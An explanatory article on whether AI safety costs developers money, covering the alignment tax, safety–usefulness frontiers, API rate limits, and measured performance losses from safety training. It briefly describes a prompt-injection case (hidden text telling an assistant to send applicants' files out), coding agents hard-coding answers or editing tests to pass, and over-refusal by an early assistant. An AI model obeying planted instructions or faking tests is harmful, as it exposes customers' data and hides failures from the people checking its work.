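# Whether AI safety and commercial utility align or trade off, and why developers commit to safety research that costs them

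## What does it mean for safety to pay or to cost?

Making an AI system safer can raise or lower its value to the company that sells it. For example, a company that sells access to an AI model may set a rate limit, which caps how many requests one account can send in a given time. The limit reduces harm by stopping spammers from flooding the service, and it also gives paying customers quicker answers. The same company may also reduce harm by withholding a newly trained model that it judges too dangerous to release, but then that model earns nothing.

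People who work on AI safety disagree about which of these cases is the usual one, partly because they use the same words for different things. Here, a safety measure is a rule, filter, limit or training step that a developer applies to a product to reduce harm. Safety research is work to understand, test or reduce the harm AI systems can do, whether or not any product uses the results. Commercial utility is what a product is worth to the customers who pay for it and, through their payments, to the developer. In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a sale and so is not reflected in the price. For example, if a fraudster buys a subscription and uses the model to write convincing scam letters, the fraudster and the developer are both satisfied with the sale, but neither has accounted for the harm to the victims.

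### The alignment tax

Researchers call an AI system aligned, roughly, when it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave the word a testable meaning for chat assistants, defining them as aligned if they are helpful, honest and harmless. The wiki entry *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, defines an alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. This cost includes developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money.

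Their entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

The idea of an alignment tax is usually credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists a page of his, dated 22 February 2017, whose title holds that aligning an artificial general intelligence adds significant development time. The origin of the phrase is less clear. The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* comes from a talk that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019,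 and Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. He said he liked "this notion", which suggests that the phrase was already in use. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with the popular term.

Christiano also identified two ways of dealing with the tax, and people still organise much of the debate around them. Companies and governments can become more willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it until developers need little persuasion to pay.

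Later writers distinguished the kinds of disadvantage that safety can bring. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asked whether a safe system could match its rivals on performance, cost and date of arrival. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, made much the same division and called the parts taxes. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one safe enough to sell. Leike suggested measuring the performance tax in extra computing. If the safer model has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match the old model's score, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100 per cent.

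Machine-learning papers tend to define the tax more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. This is easy to compute, but it leaves out delay and staff time, so the tax could be zero even if a developer took a year to achieve that.

### Windfalls and negative taxes

A safety measure can improve a model's performance (a "bonus") as well as reduce it (a "tax"). In a part of their 2021 paper headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", Askell and colleagues tested models with and without fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant placed before each task. On two tests of writing computer code, the conversations made small models worse and the two largest models noticeably better. On a test of predicting missing words, they slightly reduced performance at every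 model size. The same simple measure was therefore a tax or a bonus depending on the model and the task, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive measures might still reduce performance.

Two later blog posts named the case in which safety work is also profitable. One of them, *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, from Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) and that also improves the company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. The post defines an alignment tax as an investment with the same expected safety benefit but a net loss over that period.

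The leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This is expensive at first, but the trained model sells better and is less likely to produce something appalling. The post also cites Elicit's own product, which splits a research task into small steps that a user can inspect. Customers pay for this because their reputations depend on the results. The post ends by recruiting for Elicit, so this example calls for some caution, but the post's definition doesn't depend on it.

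*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further. In its best case, alignment properties make a system more capable, so even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt them to keep up. The main evidence is again RLHF, which every leading laboratory adopted. The authors doubt that concern about catastrophe was the reason. They call their idea speculative and accept that trade-offs would remain even after such an advance.

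A reader replied under the post that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. The reader doubted that a model would be any less capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness, and thought it might be more capable. On this view, the commercial gain comes from training for helpfulness, and harmlessness still costs the developer something. The authors answered that RLHF changes a model's behaviour far beyond its refusals, and that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability. Their answer supports RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't show that training for harmlessness would pay for itself if a developer could do it separately.

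### The safety–usefulness frontier

A simple picture from economics helps clarify this. Suppose a developer can build its assistant in four ways and has tested each with 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Harmless requests completed | Harmful requests blocked | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 70 | 60 | Inside the frontier |
| Refusal training | 85 | 75 | On the frontier |
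| Refusal training plus a checking model | 78 | 92 | On the frontier |
| No release | 0 | 100 | On the frontier |

The keyword filter blocks any request that contains a listed word, so it turns away many innocent customers and misses harmful requests that use other words. A developer that switches from the filter to refusal training gains 15 points of safety and 15 of usefulness, so the only reason to hesitate is the cost of the work. Adding a second model that checks every answer blocks 17 more harmful requests, but also 7 more harmless ones. Keeping the model off the market blocks the remaining 8 harmful requests, but gives up all of the model's remaining usefulness.

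The safety–usefulness frontier, often called a Pareto frontier, is the set of designs for which no other design is both safer and more useful. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, states that on the frontier any further gain in capability requires a loss of alignment, and vice versa, while points inside it are dominated, meaning that another available design is better on both counts.

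The two camps often have different changes in mind. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that raw language models, trained only to continue a text, are close to useless for most paid work, and that the training which constrains them creates their economic value. This resembles the move from the keyword filter to refusal training in the table. Leike worried that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be too high in a competitive market, because customers could switch to a similar model without it. His concern corresponds to the step from refusal training to the checking model. Both camps can be right about the same company in the same year and still disagree about how many improvements remain that require no trade-off, which a diagram cannot settle.

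Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two ways to get more safety out of a developer. Better techniques push the frontier outwards, so the developer gains more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up. With a larger safety budget, the developer gives up more usefulness, in the extreme by not training or deploying a model at all. If researchers found a cheaper checking model that completed 86 harmless requests and blocked 92 harmful ones, both refusal training alone and the old checker would fall inside the frontier, which is the change that advocates of a negative tax hope for.

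A developer can sometimes make safety less expensive by choosing where to spend the money. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests that if fewer than 1 per cent of tasks carry catastrophic risk, a developer could keep its expensive and very safe systems for those. Sending one task in a hundred to a system that costs ten times as much raises the total bill by only 9 per cent. This is a reply to the common objection that a laboratory with costly safeguards will lose to one without them, which assumes that the cost falls on every task. The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks beforehand, which may be the hard part.

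Young gave the frontier a mathematical form, on the assumption that a language model stores ideas as directions in a space of many dimensions. In Young (2026), *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, safety is one direction and a capability, such as arithmetic, is another, with an angle α between them. Training may shift the model's internal state by at most a distance B. If ΔC is the change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety, ΔS, is

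ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

When the safety and capability directions are at a right angle, the first term is zero, and the developer can spend the whole of B on safety without affecting capability. Young's tax rate, τ, is the share of the safety direction that overlaps with capabilities, squared so that it runs from 0 to 1. The maximum safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ), so with a tax rate of 0.36 the developer can still get 80 per cent of the full gain without losing capability. The model also allows a negative tax, where an improvement in capability points partly towards safety and so improves safety too.

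When the angle is zero, Young's equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, although he describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. They conflict when the two directions point opposite ways. Because of the squaring, τ equals 1 in both cases, so the rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked but not whether improving one helps or hurts the other. Young also grants that the earlier experiments that fit his geometry would fit any model that runs smoothly from full conflict to none.

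The frontier describes what a developer could choose, and its actual choice may be worse. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* points out that companies search among the options they know about, so a firm can sit inside the frontier without realising it. Political pressure can also lead to worse choices, according to Redwood Research. The trade-off model works when a developer picks the measures that cut the most risk for their cost, but a developer under pressure from regulators, its own staff or the public will pick the measures that satisfy them, and these may be expensive and do little.

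### Who gains, over what period, and compared with what

Even with an agreed frontier, "safety pays" can mean several things, depending first on whose gains and losses are counted. A performance tax falls on customers, who get a weaker product, and also on the developer if those customers leave. A development tax falls directly on the developer. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too. Counting only the gains and losses of OpenAI and its customers leaves out any harm the restrictions prevented to other people, such as those who might have been shown in faked pictures. A safety measure can therefore lose money for the developer and still be worth far more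 to society than it costs.

The period over which we count costs and returns matters as much. A test programme that loses money for two years and wins a large contract in the third is a tax over Elicit's period of 3 to 12 months, and a good investment over a longer one. Costs can also fall with practice. Leike reports that alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and that, by the time he wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse data and code.

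*Safety tax functions* (2024) considers how the safety tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful, defining the tax as the ratio of safety spending to capability spending at each level of power. Some safety problems have a solution that engineers find once and can then keep applying cheaply, as with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, like computer security, need new work whenever the technology advances. According to the post, the tax for most dangerous technologies probably peaks at intermediate levels of power, when much of the safety research remains to be done. If so, a low tax today would be weak evidence about the tax at its peak.

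Most of the remaining confusion comes from using different baselines. RLHF looks like a large gain over a raw language model. Leike reports that human judges on average preferred a model with alignment training and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a raw model with 175 billion, even when the raw model's prompt included a few worked examples. But the safety portion of RLHF may well be a loss compared with training for helpfulness alone. In the table, a developer that moves from the keyword filter straight to the checking model sees usefulness rise from 70 to 78 and can report a gain from safety, while a rival that started from refusal training would see usefulness fall by 7 with the same design.

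Money spent on alignment could also be spent on other things. One reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to improve its model than alignment work, every dollar it spends on alignment is a tax, even if the product gets better. Another raised the possibility that alignment work improves AI products on average, but the shortest route to a safe transformative system is still longer than the shortest route to a dangerous one. The authors agreed that this was possible. In that case, a company could profit from every safety measure it sells and still lose the race to a careless competitor.

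## When does a safety measure also serve customers?

Companies would probably limit how fast customers can use an AI service even if nobody misused the model. Rate limits are therefore a good case for examining when the interests of safety and of customers coincide and when they differ.

### How a rate limit works

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, applies rate limits to its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to send requests to its models. According to *Rate limits*, OpenAI's guide for API customers, the company counts both requests and tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per minute. A customer reaches the limit by using up either allowance. For example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute reaches the limit after 20 very short requests, even with nearly all the tokens left.

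When a program exceeds its rate limit, the API returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". OpenAI's sample error message shows a limit of 20 requests a minute and a current rate of 24. Failed requests also count towards the limit, so a program that keeps retrying without a pause stays blocked. OpenAI advises programs to wait longer after each failure and to add a small random delay, so that they don't all retry at once. A different error, 503, means that the model is overloaded.

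An organisation's allowance depends mainly on how much it has paid. One that has paid $5 enters the first paid tier and may use up to $100 worth of the service a month. One that has paid $1,000 enters the fifth, where the monthly limit is $200,000, and its rate limits usually rise as well. The limits apply to a whole organisation or project, so an app with 10,000 users has one allowance for all of them. OpenAI recommends that the app's maker set limits for individual users.

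OpenAI gives three reasons for these rules. They protect against abuse, such as an attacker flooding the API to disrupt it. They keep access fair, since one very heavy user could slow the service for everyone else. They also help OpenAI manage the total load on its servers when demand jumps. In all three cases, the harm is a slow or broken service, which directly affects paying customers.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that rate limits intended to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their expenses. For example, if a customer's faulty program sends the same request in an endless loop, a rate limit keeps the bill down until somebody notices.

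### A worked example

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second. Its 180 ordinary customers each send 5 requests a second, or 900 in all, and one spammer sends 1,100. Demand is twice what the service can handle, so if it drops requests at random, half of them fail. An ordinary customer gets 2.5 answers a second instead of 5, while the spammer gets 550.

The developer now caps every account at 20 requests a second. This cuts the spammer to 20 and total demand to 920, so the service answers every request that the cap allows. The spammer's output drops by 96 per cent, and its excess requests now return OpenAI's rate-limit error (429). None of the ordinary customers comes near the cap, so they notice only that the service works again and the overload error (503) has gone. The developer also avoids paying for twice as many servers.

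But suppose one of the 180 customers launches a popular app and needs 60 requests a second. The cap limits it to 20, so two thirds of its requests fail. The service could have answered them all, since demand would have been 895 requests a second from the other customers, 60 from the app and 20 from the spammer, or 975 in total. The cap loses this customer business without making the service more reliable for the rest.

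The spammer can also open more accounts. Five accounts use up the 100 requests a second that ordinary customers leave free, and a sixth overloads the service. With 50 accounts, the spammer sends 1,000 requests a second, total demand reaches 1,900, and 47 per cent of requests fail, nearly as many as before the cap. A lower cap would not solve this, because the developer would have to set it at 2 requests a second to hold 50 accounts to a total of 100, and an honest customer needs 5.

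Payment tiers partly help with both problems. The app's maker can build up a payment record and move to a higher limit, while the spammer has to pay for each account. But at OpenAI's prices, moving 50 accounts into the first paid tier costs only $250, which also buys usage. Honest customers who grow quickly can still run into trouble. Once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises customers to increase it by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes, so a tenfold rise would take about an hour and a half.

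Rate limits work against harms that grow with volume, but not against harms that need only one answer. A person who wants a model to explain how to make a poison sends one request, which a cap of 20 a second, or even 20 a day, would allow.

### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3

When OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it used a private beta and a review process in addition to rate limits. Every application had to pass the review before going live. OpenAI asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse. It was especially wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

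The review took applicants some work. On a request form that has since been withdrawn, OpenAI asked them for a video of each feature that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It also asked about the length of inputs and outputs and about safeguards, such as rate limits on the applicant's own users. OpenAI typically replied within two business days, sometimes with a refusal or a request for more information.

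OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and an average of 4.5 billion words a day after nine months. The business grew under the restrictions, though we can't tell from these figures how much faster it would have grown without them. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list but kept the review, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible. By then the safeguards included a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely.

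One of the volume limits was a cap on the length of the model's answers. OpenAI introduced it because it was at first worried about long misleading articles, which people running earlier influence operations had written by hand. The cap restricted customers who wanted long documents for honest purposes, but when OpenAI ran a pilot study of longer outputs, it found that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts that spread misleading content, or increase engagement with it, might be the greater risk.

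OpenAI ended the review in March 2023. Its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* quotes a second reason from the company, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved". Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said at the time that a major focus was becoming "super friendly to developers".

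The high approval rate suggests that the review delayed many honest developers to stop a few others. The rate is weaker evidence that the review prevented little harm, because some developers may have dropped risky plans after reading the guidelines, and a single rejected application might have done more damage than a hundred approved ones. If monitoring catches misuse as well as the review did, the change made the product more useful without making it less safe. OpenAI still limits volume, but it now raises the limits automatically as a customer spends more.

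### Anthropic's limits on Claude Code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells subscriptions that include Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. On 28 July 2025, it announced weekly usage limits that would start on 28 August, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. Anthropic told VentureBeat that some customers were sharing accounts or reselling access, which affected performance for everyone. In an email to subscribers, it also said that people who ran Claude continuously in the background were straining its capacity.

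Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Anthropic also mentioned one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan, which would be at least a hundred times the plan's price. Most subscribers on that plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 hours with the costlier Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so only people running several sessions at once were likely to reach the Sonnet limit, while the Opus limit was closer to an ordinary working week.

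Many paying users complained that Anthropic was punishing heavy users for the abuses of a few, although others sympathised with the company. VentureBeat pointed out that companies with long-running projects might have to buy extra usage at API rates. The estimate of 5 per cent doesn't settle the dispute, because it counts subscribers and not the work they lost, and the people who reach a weekly limit are among those who use the product most.

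It is also doubtful how much of this was a safety measure. Reselling is a safety concern because it can hide the real user, which keeps the developer from identifying and banning them. But a subscriber who leaves Claude working all night may be doing nothing dangerous. For such subscribers, the weekly limit worked mainly as a pricing rule, because the subscription price doesn't cover the computing they use and other subscribers want the same servers.

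The later changes support this reading. In March 2026 Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run out faster during busy weekday hours, and expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to a statement reproduced in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal brought 220,000 processors. With the extra capacity, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code and reversed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers.

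Anthropic also raised Claude Code's weekly limits, first temporarily by 50 per cent (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026) and then permanently from 14 September (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). At the end of October it removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan but left the weekly limits unchanged, while cheaper plans kept both limits (Infobae, *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 interpreted the move as competition for users, since OpenAI had doubled the allowances on several of its paid plans a day earlier (*Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期*, 2026).

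Capacity and competition explain most of the loosening, but Anthropic attributes the verification requirement to preventing fraud and abuse. Newer accounts keep the five-hour limit until they complete verification. A developer that can identify the few abusers has less need for a rule that slows everyone down. In the worked example, a check like this could expose the spammer with 50 accounts, and the developer could then safely raise the cap for the honest customer who needs 60 requests a second. OpenAI made a similar exchange when it replaced the review of every application with monitoring.

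Developers can also make a limit less harmful without raising it. In February 2026 a user complained that Claude Code had reached its weekly limit and stopped before it could save its state or record the unfinished work. That September, Anthropic introduced a small reserve that lets the agent look for a sensible stopping point when the five-hour allowance runs out, according to Diario TI's *Claude Code incorpora un margen de cierre al agotar la cuota* (2026). The reserve comes out of the weekly allowance, so total use stays the same. The agent may still not finish the task, and the reserve doesn't address the weekly cut-off that prompted the complaint.

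### Data, hidden instructions and faked tests

Customers have a more direct interest in safety when a fault would damage their own business. Data protection is an obvious case. A law firm that sends a client's contract to a model doesn't want the developer to train on it, because a later model might reproduce parts of it for somebody else.

In March 2023, after six months of collecting feedback from API customers, OpenAI stopped using their data for training unless they opted in. It also set a standard retention period of 30 days, with stricter options for some customers. Customers got something they wanted with no loss of performance, while OpenAI lost a source of training data. Safety and customers' wishes can still conflict over how long to keep records. A customer may want the developer to delete everything at once, but the developer then has nothing to examine if it later suspects that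 customer of fraud.

In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that the API's availability had fallen short of its own and its users' expectations for two months, and made stability its engineers' top priority. Customers notice an outage immediately but other kinds of unreliability more slowly, which affects how hard they press a developer to fix each problem.

Resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a document, is one safety measure that also serves customers. A language model receives both its user's request and the document it is working on as text, so it can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction from the user. Suppose a company uses an assistant to sort job applications, and one applicant adds a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to send the other applicants' files to an outside address. If the assistant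 obeys, the company suffers the breach and may have to explain it to the people affected, so it has good reason to want a model that resists such instructions.

How much that resistance reduces the assistant's usefulness depends on the method. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from this attack, but it couldn't follow a repair manual. If it asked for approval before every email, users would soon get annoyed and approve everything. A narrower rule might require approval only when the assistant is about to send a file to an address the company has never used. That rule would stop the theft in this example, and if it applied to 5 out of 1,000 messages, the other 995 would go out without interruption.

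Coding agents can produce faulty code that appears to work. Programmers check software with tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose a test expects the delivery charge for a 3-kilogram parcel to be £9. An agent that can't work out the general formula might write code that returns £9 for every parcel, or it might edit the test. Either way, the test passes, and the customer discovers the fault only after charging £9 to deliver a 20-kilogram parcel.

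Customers would prefer an agent that admits when it has failed, and they lose no legitimate use by getting one. But the commercial pressure to build such an agent depends on how well customers check its work. A buyer who compares two agents by the number of tests they pass will prefer the one that cheats, at least for the first few weeks. A developer that trains its agent on the same score may even teach it to cheat. Buyers can keep some tests hidden from the agent, which lets them count failures that cheating would otherwise conceal.

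Human checks can also miss errors, even when the person checking is the one best placed to stop them. Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company, used Claude to coordinate experiments with 11 outside laboratories. Infobae reports that the team identified six errors, at least three of which reached the laboratories in emails that people had sent. Anthropic still bought the company in July 2026 and took over its work on two rare muscle diseases. Because this is one case and the buyer also developed the model, it is weak evidence of how other customers would respond.

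The strongest commercial evidence dates from 2022, when OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models to the original GPT-3. OpenAI had trained these models to follow users' intentions, in work that began as research on long-term alignment. Customers liked that the models stayed on task and produced fewer harmful or incorrect answers. Customers also needed fewer worked examples in their prompts, which left more room for their own material.

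### A test for shared interests

These cases suggest that a safety measure tends to serve customers when it prevents harm they would suffer and could notice, and blocks little of their legitimate use. The table applies this test to several measures. The entries are judgements, and could change if a measure were designed differently.

| Measure | Do customers suffer the harm? | Can they notice it? | Do they lose little legitimate use? |
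|---|---|---|---|
| Cap that stops flooding | Yes | Yes, as a slow service | Yes, unless they need high volume |
| Review of every new application | Sometimes | Rarely | No, honest applicants wait too |
| Keeping customers' data out of training | Yes | With difficulty | Yes |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Yes | Often after the damage | Depends on the method |
| Training agents not to fake tests | Yes | Only with good checks | Yes |
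| Refusal to write scam letters | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests |

The word "customer" can cover people with different interests. As OpenAI noted in 2022, the user of its API may be the developer of an app or the person using that app. If a tutoring app gives children bad advice, the app's maker, which pays OpenAI, may learn of it late or never, while the children suffer the harm. The test then has a different result for the app's maker than for its users.

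A safety measure can benefit customers even when the harm it was meant to prevent falls mostly on other people. Most people who receive spam aren't OpenAI's customers, but the limits OpenAI introduced against spam also helped its customers control their bills. Customers would have little reason, however, to ask for a limit on fully automated copywriting, OpenAI's example of a use that can serve the people who pay for it and still fill the internet with worse information.

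Whether customers notice the problem is probably the easiest of the three conditions to change. If an independent tester published how often each coding agent fakes its tests, buyers could choose one that rarely does, without first finding a false delivery charge in their own accounts.

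## How much performance do safety training and safeguards cost?

A developer can measure part of the alignment tax by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2022, and the results range from a small gain to a loss of about half the model's score. Filters that run alongside a finished model don't change its abilities, but they use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

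### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The first measurements used models far weaker than today's, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers adopted their methods and vocabulary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the partly trained model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

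This made the model worse on several standard tests. To limit the damage, OpenAI mixed the last step with the kind of practice GPT-3 had originally received, which was predicting the next word of ordinary text. In simplified form, the mixed training maximises

R − βD + γL,

where R is the reward model's score, D is how far the model has moved from its state before the last step, and L is how well it still predicts ordinary text. The numbers β and γ set how much weight D and L receive, and γ is zero when there is no mixing. The table gives the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

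| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and simple arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples, where the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and mixing raised it only to 15.2. OpenAI also raised β to 100 times its normal value on a smaller version of the model, but this did not repair the losses.

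Mixing doubled the training time of the last step, but the training run for the largest InstructGPT model still used only about 1.6 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3. The lost test scores also mattered little to most customers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Public tests mainly measure classification and question answering, which made up about 18 per cent of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

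The losses in the table came from training the model to follow instructions, not from training it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and when someone asked the finished model how to steal from a grocery store, it offered tips.

Anthropic also trained for harmlessness. In the experiments for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers had ordinary conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, and training then made such answers less likely. A preference model, which serves the same purpose as OpenAI's reward model, learned from both sets of choices.

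Anthropic trained models of seven sizes this way, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The training lowered the small models' scores. It raised the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the prompt had no worked examples, and left them about the same when it had some. This fits Askell and colleagues' earlier finding that the benefits of modest alignment measures grow with a model's size.

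The gain has two caveats. The workers had mostly compared answers from the 52-billion-parameter model, so the small models were learning from judgements about text unlike their own, which may have exaggerated their losses in performance. On a programming test, RLHF modestly improved the largest model, but putting a few sample conversations in front of the same model without RLHF worked slightly better and required no further training.

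Bai and colleagues also found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness choices did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was true. Larger models handled the conflict better. When Anthropic gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest preference model became 7.4 per cent less accurate at judging helpfulness, and the largest only 1.5 per cent.

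An early version of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training had pushed the model towards refusals and stock advice before it learned to be useful, because these responses are easy to learn and score well on harmlessness. Anthropic partly corrected this imbalance by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

### Safety training in reasoning models

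Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics, science and programming. Developers typically make one by training an existing chat model further on hard problems. This can undo the chat model's safety training. The developer then has to repeat that training, which can weaken the new reasoning ability.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Safety Tax*. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from the 32-billion-parameter chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. In separate runs, they trained it for five passes over each of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every refusal follows the same brief thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses.

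They then tested each version on competition mathematics (AIME24), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and used another model to judge how many answers were harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
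| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training added 23 points to the average score, but it also more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated those answers, but it halved the average score, leaving the model worse at these tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the average score by only 7 points, but the model still gave a harmful answer to almost a third of the harmful questions.

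The two versions ended up at different levels of safety, so these results don't show that SafeChain loses less capability than DirectRefusal for the same level of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by defining the alignment tax as the capability lost when a model is brought to a fixed safety target. If the target is no more than 5 per cent harmful answers, DirectRefusal loses 31 points in meeting it. SafeChain doesn't meet it, and the table doesn't show how many points it would lose if it did.

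Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more reasoning models made from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, but the model's rate of harmful answers also fell less than with DirectRefusal, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, and that model's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

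Some of the smaller differences may be chance. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent with SafeChain means three more wrong answers. The fall from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent on MATH500 is far too large to explain this way. The SafeChain paper reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs. They trained the models only to copy example answers, and noted that the loss might not appear with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to make its R1 model safer.

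### Which kinds of training cause the loss

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for safe ones. They tried both on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, using a safety dataset called STAR-1. After SFT, the model scored roughly the same in competition mathematics but noticeably worse on the hardest questions in GPQA, a science benchmark. SFT on two other datasets, including SafeChain, reduced its reasoning scores much further. Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 made the model safer and slightly improved its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition.

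The same examples also worked better on some models than others. STAR-1 consists of text from DeepSeek-R1. On a scale from 0 to 1, SFT on it raised the DeepSeek model's safety score by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it. Jia and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the STAR-1 text and found that the text was much closer to the DeepSeek model's own output. Huang and colleagues had guessed at a similar explanation for the 1-point loss with SafeChain, which also came from a DeepSeek model.

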